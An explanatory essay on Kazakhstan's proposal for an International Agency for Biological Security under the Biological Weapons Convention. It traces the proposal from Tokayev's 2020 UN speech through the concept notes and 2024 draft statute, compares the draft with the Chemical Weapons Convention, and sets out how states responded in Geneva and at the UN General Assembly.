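# Kazakhstan's proposal for an International Agency for Biological Safety and how states responded to it

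## The 2020 proposal and the gap it was meant to fill

The International Agency for Biological Safety (IABS) is a permanent organisation that Kazakhstan wants states to create for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty against biological and toxin weapons. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev proposed it on 23 September 2020 in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. Kazakh diplomats have since written a concept note and a draft statute for it, and in 2024 they renamed it the International Agency for Biological Security. The treaty's member states, which make decisions by consensus, will decide whether to create it.

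In *Statement by President of Kazakhstan Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at the General Debate*, Tokayev (2020) made five suggestions for dealing with the COVID-19 pandemic, then in its first year. Four concerned health: more outside support for national health systems, an agreement on trade and investment in vaccines, a possible revision of the International Health Regulations to strengthen the World Health Organization (WHO), and a network of regional centres for disease control, one of which Kazakhstan offered to host. The last, which took up two sentences of the speech, was the agency. Tokayev said that the pandemic had made a "biological weapons control system" more pressing than ever, and proposed a multilateral body based on the Convention and "accountable to the UN Security Council". He did not say what the body would do, which states would belong to it or who would pay for it.

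### A treaty with no organisation behind it

The Convention entered into force in 1975 and was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons. By September 2025 it had 189 member countries, known as states parties, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background document for a UN conference. States parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or turn them to peaceful use. Four other articles recur in the debate about the agency. Article V commits states parties to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets them ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach. Article VII provides for help to a state endangered by a violation, and Article X gives states parties a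 right to take part in exchanges of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology.

No organisation exists to put the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) into practice. The Convention also does not provide for verification, meaning checks such as declarations and inspections that show whether states keep to a treaty. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the chemical weapons ban, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The nearest thing under the BWC is a yearly exchange of reports, called confidence-building measures (CBMs), which states parties agreed on in 1986. The reports cover matters such as laboratories, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. Many states do not file one. As of September 2025, the most reports filed for a single year was 113.

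The Implementation Support Unit (ISU), the Convention's secretariat, had three staff when Tokayev spoke and now has four. States parties created it in 2006. It sits in the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, but the states parties fund it and must renew its mandate at each Review Conference, their main decision-making meeting, held about every five years. Even this small operation has trouble with money. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, noted in CBW Events' *MX5 on institutional strengthening* (2021) that unpaid dues had left too little in the account for the annual meeting of states parties that November. The meeting did take place.

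States parties had tried to do better. From 1995 a negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group worked on a legally binding protocol to the Convention. Its chairman, Tibor Tóth, boiled a 343-page draft full of disputed passages down to a 218-page compromise, as the US government's International Information Programs (2001) reported at the time. NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on weapons of mass destruction, lists what the compromise contained:

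- mandatory declarations of the facilities and activities that a state could most easily turn to weapons work
- consultations on doubtful declarations, with the possibility of a visit to the site
- visits to randomly chosen facilities to check that declarations were accurate
- investigations on demand, where one state accused another of developing, making or using biological weapons

On 25 July 2001 the head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. He said that Washington's basic concerns had not changed during the talks and that no appropriate balance was possible. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* (Whitehair and Brugger, 2001) records that the negotiations then collapsed. At the Review Conference later that year the United States also asked for a formal end to the Ad Hoc Group, but the Arms Control Association reported that no other country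 supported this. The group therefore kept its mandate, but it stopped meeting. Twenty years later, many states of the Non-Aligned Movement were still calling for the protocol talks to resume, and the United States still said it would oppose this unless the technical and political problems of 2001 were solved. Any proposal for an agency with inspectors has to overcome this disagreement.

### From two sentences to a concept note

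For some months, the speech was the only source of detail on the proposal. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, got no further details from Kazakh missions when he wrote about the idea in The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2020), so he analysed the wording. "Agency" suggested a department of something larger, perhaps a subsidiary body of the UN. "Multilateral" suggested an organisation that its member states govern themselves and that reports to the UN by agreement, as the OPCW and the IAEA do. Neither reading fit easily with an agency that was accountable to the Security Council, with no mention of the General Assembly. Zanders also considered attaching the agency to the ISU, but states parties would then have to agree on its staff and budget every five years. He asked Kazakhstan to explain the reference to the Council. The Convention already gives the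 Council several roles, and states tend to see these as an obstacle to using the articles concerned because the Council's decisions are unpredictable.

Zanders expected the agency to cooperate with the WHO and to handle weapons and research that could lead to them, which the WHO does not normally deal with. He thought the proposal worth pursuing and suggested two jobs for the agency. The first was to make the CBMs useful during an outbreak. States report outbreaks once a year, long after the event, and many governments lack the staff to translate or analyse what others send. Under his scheme, a state would tell the agency about an unusual outbreak as it happened and say whether it looked natural, accidental or deliberate. The agency would immediately pass this on to everyone, and a state that kept quiet would give others a reason to ask questions. The second job concerned requests for help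 under Article VII. Participants in tabletop exercises between 2016 and 2019 had hesitated to invoke the article because doing so amounts to alleging a breach of the treaty and could escalate a conflict. Under Zanders's scheme, a state could first submit its evidence to the agency, which would already know about the outbreak.

Kazakhstan followed with its own version, a concept note that it says it first circulated in May 2021 (Kazakhstan, 2024). The published text, the four-page *Concept note on the creation of an International Agency for Biological Safety* (2021), went to a meeting of experts in Geneva that September. It begins with the gaps that the agency is meant to close. Kazakhstan argues that COVID-19 showed how badly prepared states were for mass infection, and so for a biological weapon. It describes the risk that terrorists or criminals could obtain dangerous agents as a weakness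 of the 1972 regime. It also says that no competent international body existed to counter disinformation, such as accusations that laboratories and weapons programmes had produced the COVID-19 virus. The last gap concerns peaceful research, which Kazakhstan considers risky because harmful agents can escape from stocks.

The last gap is the hardest one for an inspectorate. Laboratories need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and treatments, so possession proves little, and whether a state complies depends partly on what it intends to do with them. Kazakhstan acknowledges that this makes verification difficult, but proposes modelling the agency on the IAEA, with "mandated powers to conduct inspection activities", while also learning from the OPCW and the nuclear test ban organisation. IAEA inspectors can measure and count nuclear material, but bacteria can be regrown from a few vials.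 *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) argues that material accountancy will not work for the BWC, because the ban depends on purpose and not on particular things or amounts. The concept note does not resolve this problem. Its list of the agency's 16 functions does not include inspections, and it does not specify who could request one or what inspectors could see. On the COVID-19 accusations, Kazakhstan wanted a body that could refute false claims about an outbreak, but it likewise set out no procedure for finding out where an outbreak came from.

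Two other ideas in the note were bound to be sensitive. One is a multilateral export control mechanism based on the principles of the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate their export licensing to keep chemical and biological goods out of weapons. Kazakhstan added "inclusiveness and fairness" to those principles, presumably with countries outside the group in mind. Export controls are in tension with Article X, and Littlewood and Lentzos point out that Iran in particular cares most about technology transfer and the removal of sanctions in these negotiations. The other idea is a UN register of biological discoveries that have possible military uses. It could help a weapons programme as well as a regulator, and Kazakhstan did not specify in the note who could read it.

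The 16 functions range well beyond arms control. Kazakhstan did not sort them by field, and several could go in more than one place, but a rough division looks like this:

| Field | Functions in the 2021 concept note |
|---|---|
| Arms control | Oversee developments in biotechnology; assess possible dual uses; prevent the use of advances for weapons; develop a system of guarantees against such use; keep the register of discoveries; compile and analyse mandatory CBM reports; draw up a catalogue of CBMs |
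| Public health and laboratory safety | Keep pathogens from spreading outside laboratories; help organise vaccine projects and make vaccines available to all countries; promote research on biological safety, health and the environment; encourage research against dangerous pathogens |
| Both | Build states' capacity to detect and combat biological threats; exchange information on outbreaks; coordinate requests for help under Article VII; review science and share information on pathogens; work with research centres on biological defences open to all states |

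Arms control has the longest list, but the agency's charter would put health, safety and the exchange of scientific information first and leave the system of guarantees against military use to "subsequent steps". The arms control row also includes CBM reports, which Kazakhstan's note calls mandatory. This would change existing practice, because states parties have only a political commitment to submit them.

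In The Trench's *Biological weapons* (2025), Zanders suggests why a proposal for a weapons treaty included vaccine supply. He infers that the idea grew out of Kazakhstan's own biosafety legislation. In May 2020, four months before the speech, an advisory body called the National Council for Public Trust had asked for a national biosafety system that would follow common standards and work across borders. The resulting law treats natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks as parts of one problem. Zanders reads Tokayev's four health suggestions as coming from the principles behind that law, with the agency as the overarching body. He adds that Kazakh and Russian each have a single word for both biosafety (keeping people safe from pathogens) and biosecurity (keeping pathogens safe from people), so "safety" in the agency's name probably covered both. His account explains the mixture in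 the concept note rather well, but the evidence is circumstantial. He relies largely on a Kazakh scientist's conference presentation in October 2025, and the law, which Tokayev signed only in May 2022, does not mention the agency.

The note partly answered Zanders's 2020 questions about legal status. The Convention would be the legal basis, and the agency would be an intergovernmental organisation with a special agreement linking it to the UN, much like the IAEA. It would report periodically to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The note kept the phrase about accountability to the Council but did not say what the Council could order the agency to do. Membership would be open to "all interested states, primarily the BWC member states", so countries outside the treaty could join and countries inside it could decline. Members would pay according to the scale that the UN uses for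 its own budget. The staff would be small, with some working remotely from different countries. The note left other financial questions until states had agreed on the concept.

### First reactions in Geneva

At the expert meeting of 8 September 2021, most of the delegations that mentioned the note welcomed it, and many of them said that details such as the agency's scope were still open, according to Guthrie's report for CBW Events. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* (2022), identifies three points of contention: what accountability to the Security Council meant, how the agency would relate to the ISU, and where it would overlap with existing bodies. At the annual meeting in November, speakers called the proposal worthy of further consideration (Guthrie 2021), which did not commit any state to supporting it.

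States were divided over the Security Council's role that autumn, for reasons that had little to do with Kazakhstan. At the same expert meeting, Russia argued that only the Council, where it has a veto, could start an investigation into the alleged use of biological weapons. Other states objected that the UN Secretary-General can already order one without the Council. In November the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, rejected a Russian resolution on the Secretary-General's powers by 64 votes to 31, with 77 abstentions. The European Union had told the committee that Russia's real aim was to subordinate those powers to the Council. The concept note does not mention the Secretary-General's role, but countries that had just argued over it were unlikely to readily accept an agency that answered to the Council.

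Kazakhstan had promised an international conference on the proposal and held it in Geneva on 12 April 2022, the day after the preparatory committee for the next Review Conference finished its work there. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy hosted it and mentioned the Kazakh government's initiative and support in its invitation, *Hybrid Conference on Kazakhstan's Initiative of an International Agency for Biological Safety*. The Astana Times reported in *Experts Discuss Kazakhstan's Initiative to Create Global Agency to Address Biosecurity Issues* (2022) that representatives of all five permanent members of the Security Council attended. Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, and György Molnár, who had chaired the 2016 Review Conference, also took part.

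Kazakhstan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Geneva Hosted an International Conference on International Agency for Biological Safety* (2022), wrote that participants had stressed how relevant the initiative was. The summary that Kazakhstan (2022) submitted to the Review Conference, *Conference on Kazakhstan's Initiative of an International Agency for Biological Safety (IABS)*, is much franker. It attributes no remark to any person or country, so it is impossible to tell a government's objection from an academic's, but the list of objections is long:

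- Accountability to the Security Council "could be difficult for some countries". The agency ought to be under the control of the Convention's states parties. UN bodies should not interfere in its work, though it might report to the UN as the OPCW does.
- Organising vaccine projects could duplicate the work of the WHO, which was itself in the middle of a reform.
- The ISU cost about 1.03 million US dollars at its existing size, and contributions did not cover even that. The IAEA's regular budget for 2020 was around 383.5 million euros.
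- The tasks were far too ambitious for the small staff that Kazakhstan had in mind.
- Since the note did not clearly embed the agency in the Convention, two parallel processes could arise, with different members and different obligations.
- Experts should first work out what was politically and technically feasible on export controls, and people should be careful about speaking of "control" over science.

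Participants were divided on verification. Some wanted the agency to have a strong mandate for it, with protection for companies' confidential information and intellectual property, and there was support for an organisation devoted mainly to compliance. Others recommended a clear break with the 2001 protocol and a modest start with few functions. Practical suggestions included a trained rapid response team, which the agency could send after an accident or attack if the state concerned requested it, and a scientific advisory board of 15 to 20 experts. The agency could also match offers of training and equipment with the countries that needed them, or certify that laboratories met an international standard for managing biological risks. I think these suggestions were the more usable part of the advice Kazakhstan received that day, and none of them depends on settling the argument over inspections.

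### The Ninth Review Conference

Kazakhstan brought three papers to the Ninth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. It tabled the concept note again as BWC/CONF.IX/WP.3 and the summary of the April conference as WP.4. In WP.5 it asked the conference to set up a working group to create the IABS. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, dates a revised version of this request to the opening day. The next day, the Kazakh delegation held a side event to gather support for such a group, the news site DKNews (2022) reported.

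It did not get one, and the BWC's *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) mentions the agency only in the annexed list of papers. Kazakhstan also appears to have had little formal backing. A rival request from Canada and the Netherlands for a temporary working group of experts is listed with more than two dozen co-sponsors, while Kazakhstan submitted both versions of its own request alone.

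What the conference did create was a general Working Group on the strengthening of the Convention, open to all states parties. One participant in the April discussions had suggested much the same thing, a broad group in which Kazakhstan's proposal would be one item among several. The Working Group's task is to recommend measures, legally binding ones included, to "strengthen and institutionalise the Convention in all its aspects". It has seven topics:

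- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- scientific and technological developments
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- assistance, response and preparedness under Article VII
- organisational, institutional and financial arrangements

The conference also decided to develop two mechanisms, one to support cooperation and assistance under Article X and one to review science and technology and advise states parties. It left the Working Group to recommend how to set them up. It added a fourth post to the ISU, but only for 2023 to 2027. It did not change the old Ad Hoc Group's mandate, so countries that want to resume the protocol talks made no concessions.

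The Working Group acts by consensus, so a single state can block its report. Its recommendations go to the Tenth Review Conference, due by 2027, or to an earlier special conference if states parties ask for one. The group received 15 meeting days a year for four years and was asked to finish before the end of 2025 if possible. According to Littlewood and Lentzos, when it divided up those 60 days in March 2023, it set aside ten for compliance and verification and four for organisational, institutional and financial questions, the topic that covers a new agency.

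## What the agency would do under the 2023 and 2024 papers

Kazakhstan presented two new documents on the proposed agency at the Working Group's third session, in December 2023. UNODA lists them as an updated concept paper and possible elements of a draft statute, the founding treaty the agency would need. Kazakhstan revised both in November 2024. The *Updated concept paper on an International Agency for Biological Security (IABS)* (2024) gives the reasoning, and *Possible elements of a Draft Statute of an International Agency* (2024) is laid out as a finished treaty, with a preamble and 24 articles.

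The draft statute replaces the 16 functions of the 2021 concept note with Articles II to VII, which cover verification, confidence-building, help after an attack, peaceful cooperation, science and national implementation. These are six of the Working Group's seven topics, and the agency itself is Kazakhstan's proposal for the seventh, institutional arrangements. The statute drops the vaccine projects, the register of discoveries with military uses and the multilateral export control mechanism. Instead of taking part in that mechanism, members would only have to tell the agency what export controls they apply.

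The Security Council's role shrank more slowly. In 2021 Kazakhstan still wanted the agency to be accountable to the Council. Zanders, in The Trench, credits the 2023 papers with removing several ambiguities. But BWPP's *WG discussions on organizational, institutional and financial arrangements* (2023), a daily report for a network of non-governmental organisations, reports that delegations still disagreed about the Council's part in overseeing the agency when Kazakhstan introduced those papers. Under the 2024 draft the agency would answer to its members, send its annual report to the UN General Assembly, as the OPCW and the IAEA do, and report to the Council only "when appropriate". Kazakhstan also argued that a single organisation for all the mechanisms under discussion in Geneva would save money.

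### Organs and tasks

The agency would have a Conference of Member States, an Executive Council and a Technical Secretariat. The OPCW has the same three organs, and the BWC Ad Hoc Group planned them for the organisation that would have run the failed protocol. The Conference would meet once a year, and each member would have one vote. It would adopt the budget, elect a smaller group of members to the Council, and appoint a Director-General for four years, renewable once. The Council would supervise the secretariat and take up compliance concerns between the Conference's sessions.

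The ISU already does some of the secretariat's work by collecting and circulating the CBM reports. In *Confidence-Building Measures under the Biological Weapons Convention*, Feakes (2023), the head of the ISU, calls them the Convention's only formal tool for promoting transparency. The agency would take over this system, including its files, money and staff, on the day the agency's statute entered into force. Kazakhstan proposes the transfer because the reports could later form part of a verification system with some binding and some voluntary declarations.

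The agency would also host the two mechanisms that the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop. For cooperation and assistance, it would keep a database of offers and requests, manage a trust fund of voluntary donations and start training programmes for developing countries. For science, it would host an advisory body to follow developments such as gene editing, gain-of-function research (which gives a pathogen new or stronger properties) and the use of artificial intelligence. Kazakhstan left the design of the science body to the BWC's states parties, whose agreed terms would become an annex to the statute. States parties were still negotiating both mechanisms in August 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

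Each member would also name a national authority to deal with the agency, and would report the laws and other measures it uses to carry out the Convention. As in the 2021 note, members would share the costs according to the UN's scale of assessments, now adjusted because not every UN member would belong. If the United States and China, the two largest contributors on that scale, stayed out, the other members' shares would rise.

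A member two full years behind on its payments would lose its vote unless the Conference excused it. Unpaid dues were still a problem for the Convention in September 2023, when the chair of that year's meeting of states parties wrote that a significant number of them had not paid for the year (BWPP, *Organizational, institutional and financial aspects*, 2023). Kazakhstan does not estimate the agency's cost. It suggests Geneva as the seat but leaves the location blank in the statute.

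### The agency first, verification later

The draft statute contains very little about verification, the agency's most contentious task. Article II makes the agency the "main framework" for verifying compliance, based on a Verification Annex that the BWC's states parties would adopt later. Until then, the secretariat would plan and prepare.

The draft sets limits on whatever members agree. The secretariat must avoid undue intrusion into permitted activities, avoid hampering economic or technological development, and protect confidential information under rules that members have yet to write. Kazakhstan did not specify what a state would have to declare, which sites inspectors could visit or who could demand a visit.

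Kazakhstan cites the IAEA as a precedent for this order of events. The IAEA was founded in 1957, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 obliged states without nuclear weapons to conclude inspection agreements with it. Kazakhstan argues that states parties could similarly agree in principle that the IABS will verify the BWC, and then work out how. It expects those talks to take time because so many facilities handle biological agents, most of that work has both peaceful and military uses, and biology changes so quickly.

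Starting this way would let staff test methods before negotiators needed them, and countries that mainly want cooperation or scientific advice would not have to wait for a deal on inspections. However, BWPP noted that delegates in the Working Group repeatedly said "form should follow function". On that view, states would first decide what they want checked and then design an institution to check it.

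The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the IABS would have no existing inspection system to build on. When states negotiated the NPT, the IAEA already had the power under its own statute to inspect nuclear facilities and had been doing so since the early 1960s. The NPT extended that system to many more countries. The IAEA's method of counting material would not work for bacteria.

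The IAEA's history supports the narrower point that an agency can be useful before it has a full verification mandate. The IAEA also promoted the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the IABS's equivalent work would have to be cooperation and assistance.

### If a state reports an attack

Suppose that a country finds anthrax in several cities at once and concludes that a neighbour released it. Both countries belong to the BWC.

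Today the victim could file a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI and ask for an investigation. Russia made the first such request in October 2022, over what it called military biological activities in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Lentzos describes the abstentions as a protest against Russia's manoeuvres. Russia's complaint concerned laboratories rather than an attack, and most of the Council found its evidence unconvincing, so a state that had been attacked might win more support. But a permanent member could veto the investigation even if the evidence was strong.

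The victim could also ask for help under Article VII. Other states parties have promised to provide it if the Council decides that a violation of the Convention has put the country in danger. They can help sooner, as past Review Conferences have said, but they have no duty to until the Council decides. Nobody would be in charge of the relief effort.

The country could seek an investigation without the Council by turning to the UN Secretary-General. A 1987 General Assembly resolution gave the Secretary-General the power to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. Lentzos calls this the only independent international instrument for investigating the alleged use of biological weapons. The Secretary-General has no permanent team of inspectors for these investigations. Governments nominate experts and laboratories, and UNODA keeps the roster. In July 2026 the roster held 649 qualified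 experts, 139 consultants and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

Training for these experts relies heavily on donations and reaches few people at a time. The basic course that month took 16 experts from 11 countries. A team could collect samples, interview witnesses and report on whether someone had used a weapon, but it would not be responsible for treating the sick.

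If the agency existed and the country had joined it, the country would still have all these options. Under Article IV of the draft statute, it could also ask other members for assistance through the agency "pending a decision" by the Security Council. The secretariat could search its database, in which each donor would have stated whether its offer also covered victims of a biological attack. If the country had also asked the Secretary-General to investigate, the agency would have to support the investigation with all its means at the request of either the country or the Secretary-General. Meanwhile, the Executive Council could discuss the accusation and call a special session of the Conference.

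The agency would therefore mostly speed up and coordinate relief, and members could decline to help. It would have no power to investigate the attack unless the later annex gave it that power.

Kazakhstan's draft sets no deadlines and has no procedure for judging whether a request for help is well founded. The OPCW has both under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the 1993 treaty that it enforces. When a member asks for help after a chemical attack, the OPCW's Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and normally report within 72. Its council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide, by simple majority, whether to send more help.

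To use Article IV, a country has to allege a violation of the Convention. Fear of making that accusation held back participants in the Article VII exercises that Zanders described in 2020. It is also unclear whether the country would have to go to the Security Council before the agency could help. If so, the agency would shorten the wait for help but would not reduce the diplomatic risk.

Even this modest way around the Security Council may be awkward for Kazakhstan, which belongs to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance. In December 2023 Russia submitted a paper on the alliance's behalf that, according to Lentzos, called it unacceptable to create mechanisms that duplicate the Convention's functions and "bypass the UN Security Council". The paper's examples were voluntary laboratory visits and a UN investigation unit, so Kazakhstan can argue that the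 objection does not apply to emergency relief.

Some of the benefit may also come without an agency. In 2026 the Working Group provisionally adopted recommendations for carrying out Article VII, according to UNODA's *Operationalizing Article VII of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

### Comparison with the Chemical Weapons Convention

Zanders thinks that the draft statute is too detailed for this stage. Some articles approach the precision of the CWC, he writes in The Trench, which may leave negotiators little room while they still have to agree on many of the agency's functions. Much of the detail closely follows the CWC. Both texts have 24 articles, and the last twelve cover the same subjects in the same order. In one clause Kazakhstan even refers to the entry into force of "this Convention" where it must mean the statute. The differences are mostly in the parts that give the OPCW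 its powers:

| Subject | Draft statute of the IABS (2024) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rules | States parties would write them later | A detailed annex has been part of the treaty from the start |
| Suspected breach | The Council considers the matter and informs members | Any member can demand an inspection, which the council can stop only by a three-quarters majority |
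| Proven breach | No penalties | The conference can suspend a member's rights, recommend collective measures and refer grave cases to the UN |
| Seats on the Executive Council | Number left blank; a member that has served two years must wait ten | 41, some of them for the countries with the most significant chemical industries |
| Conference decisions on substance | Consensus as far as possible, with no rule for when it fails | Consensus as far as possible, then a two-thirds majority after 24 hours |
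| Amendments | Every member must ratify | No member may vote against, and all those that voted in favour must ratify; technical changes are easier |
| Entry into force | 180 days after the 65th ratification, and at least two years after signing opens | The same |

The blank seat numbers are normal in an early draft, since regional groups would bargain over them. The ten-year wait between terms is a bigger problem because it would limit the United States, China or India to about two years on the Council in every twelve. The CWC's industry seats, by contrast, let the largest chemical producers serve almost continuously. These three countries have some of the largest biotechnology industries, so inspectors would have a lot to examine there, and they would probably want a permanent say in how the agency treats those industries.

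The missing voting rule could stop the agency from working. If one OPCW member objects to a budget, the others can wait a day and outvote it. In the same situation, the IABS Conference would have no way to proceed. It could fill the gap in its rules of procedure, but it is unclear from the draft whether a simple majority could adopt them. Until the Conference filled the gap, a single country might be able to hold up the agency as it can hold up BWC meetings.

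The rule on amendments conflicts with the plan to add verification later. In the concept paper, Kazakhstan expects states parties to revise the statute once they have agreed on a verification system. Yet a revision would take effect only after every member had ratified it, so one reluctant government or slow parliament could delay the agency's new powers. The annexes are part of the statute, so even a small change to the science body's terms might need ratification by every member. The CWC avoids this with a simpler procedure for technical and administrative changes.

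### An agency with a third of the states parties

Sixty-five ratifications would be about a third of the BWC's 189 states parties. The threshold suited the CWC because it was a new treaty, so countries that stayed out had no existing arrangements to lose. The BWC's states parties already share a secretariat and a reporting system, and up to 124 of them could be outside the agency when it took these over.

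Under Article III of the draft, the agency's members would ask UNODA to hand over the files, staff and money for the CBM reports. But the ISU answers to all states parties, so 65 of them could not give its resources away. If UNODA refused, the agency would have to build a second reporting system, and its members would pay for both. If UNODA agreed, the other states parties would have to send their reports to an organisation they had not joined, or find someone else to circulate them. Kazakhstan's draft does not provide for reports from non-members.

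The ISU could continue to serve states parties that had not joined the agency. Guthrie, in BWPP's report on institutional questions, expected states parties to extend the ISU's mandate while a new institution was negotiated and ratified. Kazakhstan has no comparable plan for the years afterwards, when some states parties would belong to the agency and others would not. The science body has the same problem, because all states parties would design it but, under Article VI, only the agency's members would oversee its work.

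The accession clause is also loosely worded. Only BWC states parties could sign the statute, but once it was in force "any State" could accede, a phrase that also appears in the CWC. Read literally, the clause means that a country that had never joined the BWC could belong to the agency and help oversee the BWC, while many BWC states parties could not. Kazakhstan presumably did not intend this, since the preamble describes the members as BWC states parties.

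A Review Conference could prevent the split by deciding when and how the ISU's work would pass to the agency, but that decision would need consensus. Kazakhstan could instead raise the number of ratifications required, though this would mean a longer wait. The CWC took almost four years to reach 65 ratifications.

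## How other states responded in 2023 and 2024

Groups of countries first endorsed Kazakhstan's proposal in March 2023, nine months before the Working Group debated the agency. A summit of the Non-Aligned Movement's contact group on COVID-19 approved a chair's summary in which the participating delegations "took note with interest the initiative". Ministers of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC) went a little further, welcoming the initiative and supporting an exchange of views, involving experts from their countries, on how to put it into practice. Kazakhstan cites both statements in its 2024 concept paper.

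This language was cautious. Diplomats "take note" of an idea to acknowledge it without backing it, and the contact group existed to deal with the pandemic, so it did not speak for the whole Movement on biological weapons. The OIC's welcome was warmer, but the ministers mainly supported more discussion. Such statements also did not bind individual governments. Iran, which belongs to both the Movement and the OIC, warned in December against creating an agency too soon.

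### The debate of December 2023

The Working Group spent the last day of its third session, 8 December 2023, on organisational, institutional and financial questions. Kazakhstan presented its concept paper and draft statute that day. One of its diplomats, Arsen Omarov, was also helping to steer discussion of these questions with colleagues from Pakistan and Japan.

In his daily report for BWPP, Guthrie described "broad expressions of support", some for the agency and some for the chance to discuss what kind of institution the Convention needed. He gave no numbers for either group. Kazakhstan offered the only specific design in the debate, so a country that wanted some kind of institution had little else to welcome.

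Some delegations worried that the agency would duplicate the work of other bodies. Those who wanted to settle an institution's functions before its form added that it must be a means to an end. There were also questions about whether the Implementation Support Unit (ISU) or a new body would support the two planned mechanisms.

Many delegations praised the ISU, and some wanted to make it permanent unless a Review Conference decided to replace it. This would be a much cheaper way to strengthen the Convention than founding an agency. In a position paper, the European Union suggested that states parties could upgrade the ISU to a secretariat. It called for independence, stable finances and no overlap with other bodies, but did not mention Kazakhstan's proposal.

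Kazakhstan proposes creating the agency first and adding verification later. Iran (2023) objected to this order. Its delegate said states parties should be careful not to replace the ISU with an organisation that had a comprehensive mandate until they had concluded a comprehensive and legally binding protocol. Iran wanted the protocol to cover all of the Convention, including what it considers discriminatory export controls, and found it "very problematic" to discuss single elements separately. If the agency already existed, other countries would presumably be less eager to negotiate the remaining elements.

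Iran did agree with Kazakhstan about emergency relief. Its delegate said that conflicting interests in the Security Council slow decisions, and he wanted a procedure for sending humanitarian help quickly whatever the Council decided.

At the end of the session, Russia questioned the status of working papers that the European Union had submitted, and no other delegation spoke in support of Russia. The meeting had to move to a smaller room without interpreters and adopted its report at 20:19. The report was only a factual record of the session, so the difficulty of adopting it suggests how hard it would be to reach consensus on a new organisation.

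### A resolution in the General Assembly

In the autumn of 2024 Kazakhstan took the matter to the UN General Assembly, which cannot tell the Working Group what to do but can adopt resolutions by majority vote. Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Saudi Arabia submitted draft resolution L.73 on 17 October, also on behalf of Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, according to the General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2024). Kazakhstan's delegate told the committee that the draft did not duplicate the resolution on the Convention that Hungary submits every year, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Sends Six Texts on Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

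The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Jian at the Thematic Debate* (2024) supported creating an international organisation "dedicated to biological arms control and biosecurity" and, "in this regard", Kazakhstan's draft. China also wanted the Working Group's efforts to lead to a legally binding protocol with a verification mechanism, and urged "some countries" to stop obstructing one.

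Shen cited the draft under a title ending with the words "by establishing a specialized body", which are not in the title given in the committee's report. A United Nations summary of the Assembly's final vote, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*, describes a request to the Secretary-General to collect states' views on whether an agency was feasible, but the adopted resolution contains no such request. Both details may come from an earlier and more ambitious draft. The European Union thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, so they had probably weakened the text to avoid a vote.

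The agency appears in the fourth paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Strengthening and institutionalizing the Convention* (2024), where the Assembly encourages the Working Group to "further consider" measures to strengthen and institutionalise the Convention, in particular how to proceed on organisational matters. The options it names are "the possibility of an international agency for biological security" and "other institutional arrangements". The First Committee adopted the text without a vote on 4 November, and the full Assembly did the same on 2 December, making it resolution 79/79.

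Several delegations explained on 4 November what they had and had not agreed to. In its *EU General Statement* (2024), which five candidate countries joined, the European Union said it would be premature to endorse "one specific solution" before the Working Group had finished. It wanted to keep the group's deliberations free from "external pressure or parallel processes". In its *Explanation of vote under the Other Weapons of Mass Destruction Cluster* (2024), Switzerland similarly said that states should strengthen the Convention's institutions within the Convention and through the Working Group. These objections were partly about where states should make the decision. A majority in New York could outvote a minority, as the First Committee had outvoted Russia in 2021, whereas any state party can block a decision in Geneva.

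The United States objected to the agency itself. In the *Cluster 2 Explanation of Vote Before the Vote* (2024), US Ambassador Bruce Turner said that his country was pleased to join the consensus but differed with Kazakhstan on the scope and governance of any future organisation. He described the 2020 proposal as a plan to oversee "all international health and peaceful biological activities" and implement the Convention. That was an exaggeration, although the 2021 concept note gave some grounds for it by including vaccine projects and laboratory safety work. The United States wanted "a self-governing organization" with a mandate distinct from those of the existing health and biological bodies.

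Singapore, which spoke in 2024, was the most favourable of the four. It supported in principle a technical agency to implement the Convention, and wanted the discussion to stay in the Working Group. Its delegate said the agency would need operational independence so that outsiders could not interfere with its work, including investigations of possible violations. The delegate also said the Convention's states parties should oversee the agency, as members do at the IAEA and the OPCW.

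Zanders, in The Trench, thinks these countries were responding to an older version of the proposal. This is clearly true of the United States, which referred to the 2020 version, and Kazakhstan did not issue its revised papers until 28 November. But better drafting could not have satisfied the EU or Switzerland, which mainly wanted the Working Group to decide.

The text does not support his stronger claim that, because the resolution passed without a vote, "all states have accepted the necessity of an international organisation". A government can encourage a group to consider a possibility and later reject it, and one that only wanted a larger ISU could find that option under "other institutional arrangements". Adoption without a vote is also weak evidence of enthusiasm, since it only requires that no state insist on voting. Iran let the resolution pass less than a year after warning against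 an agency with a comprehensive mandate.

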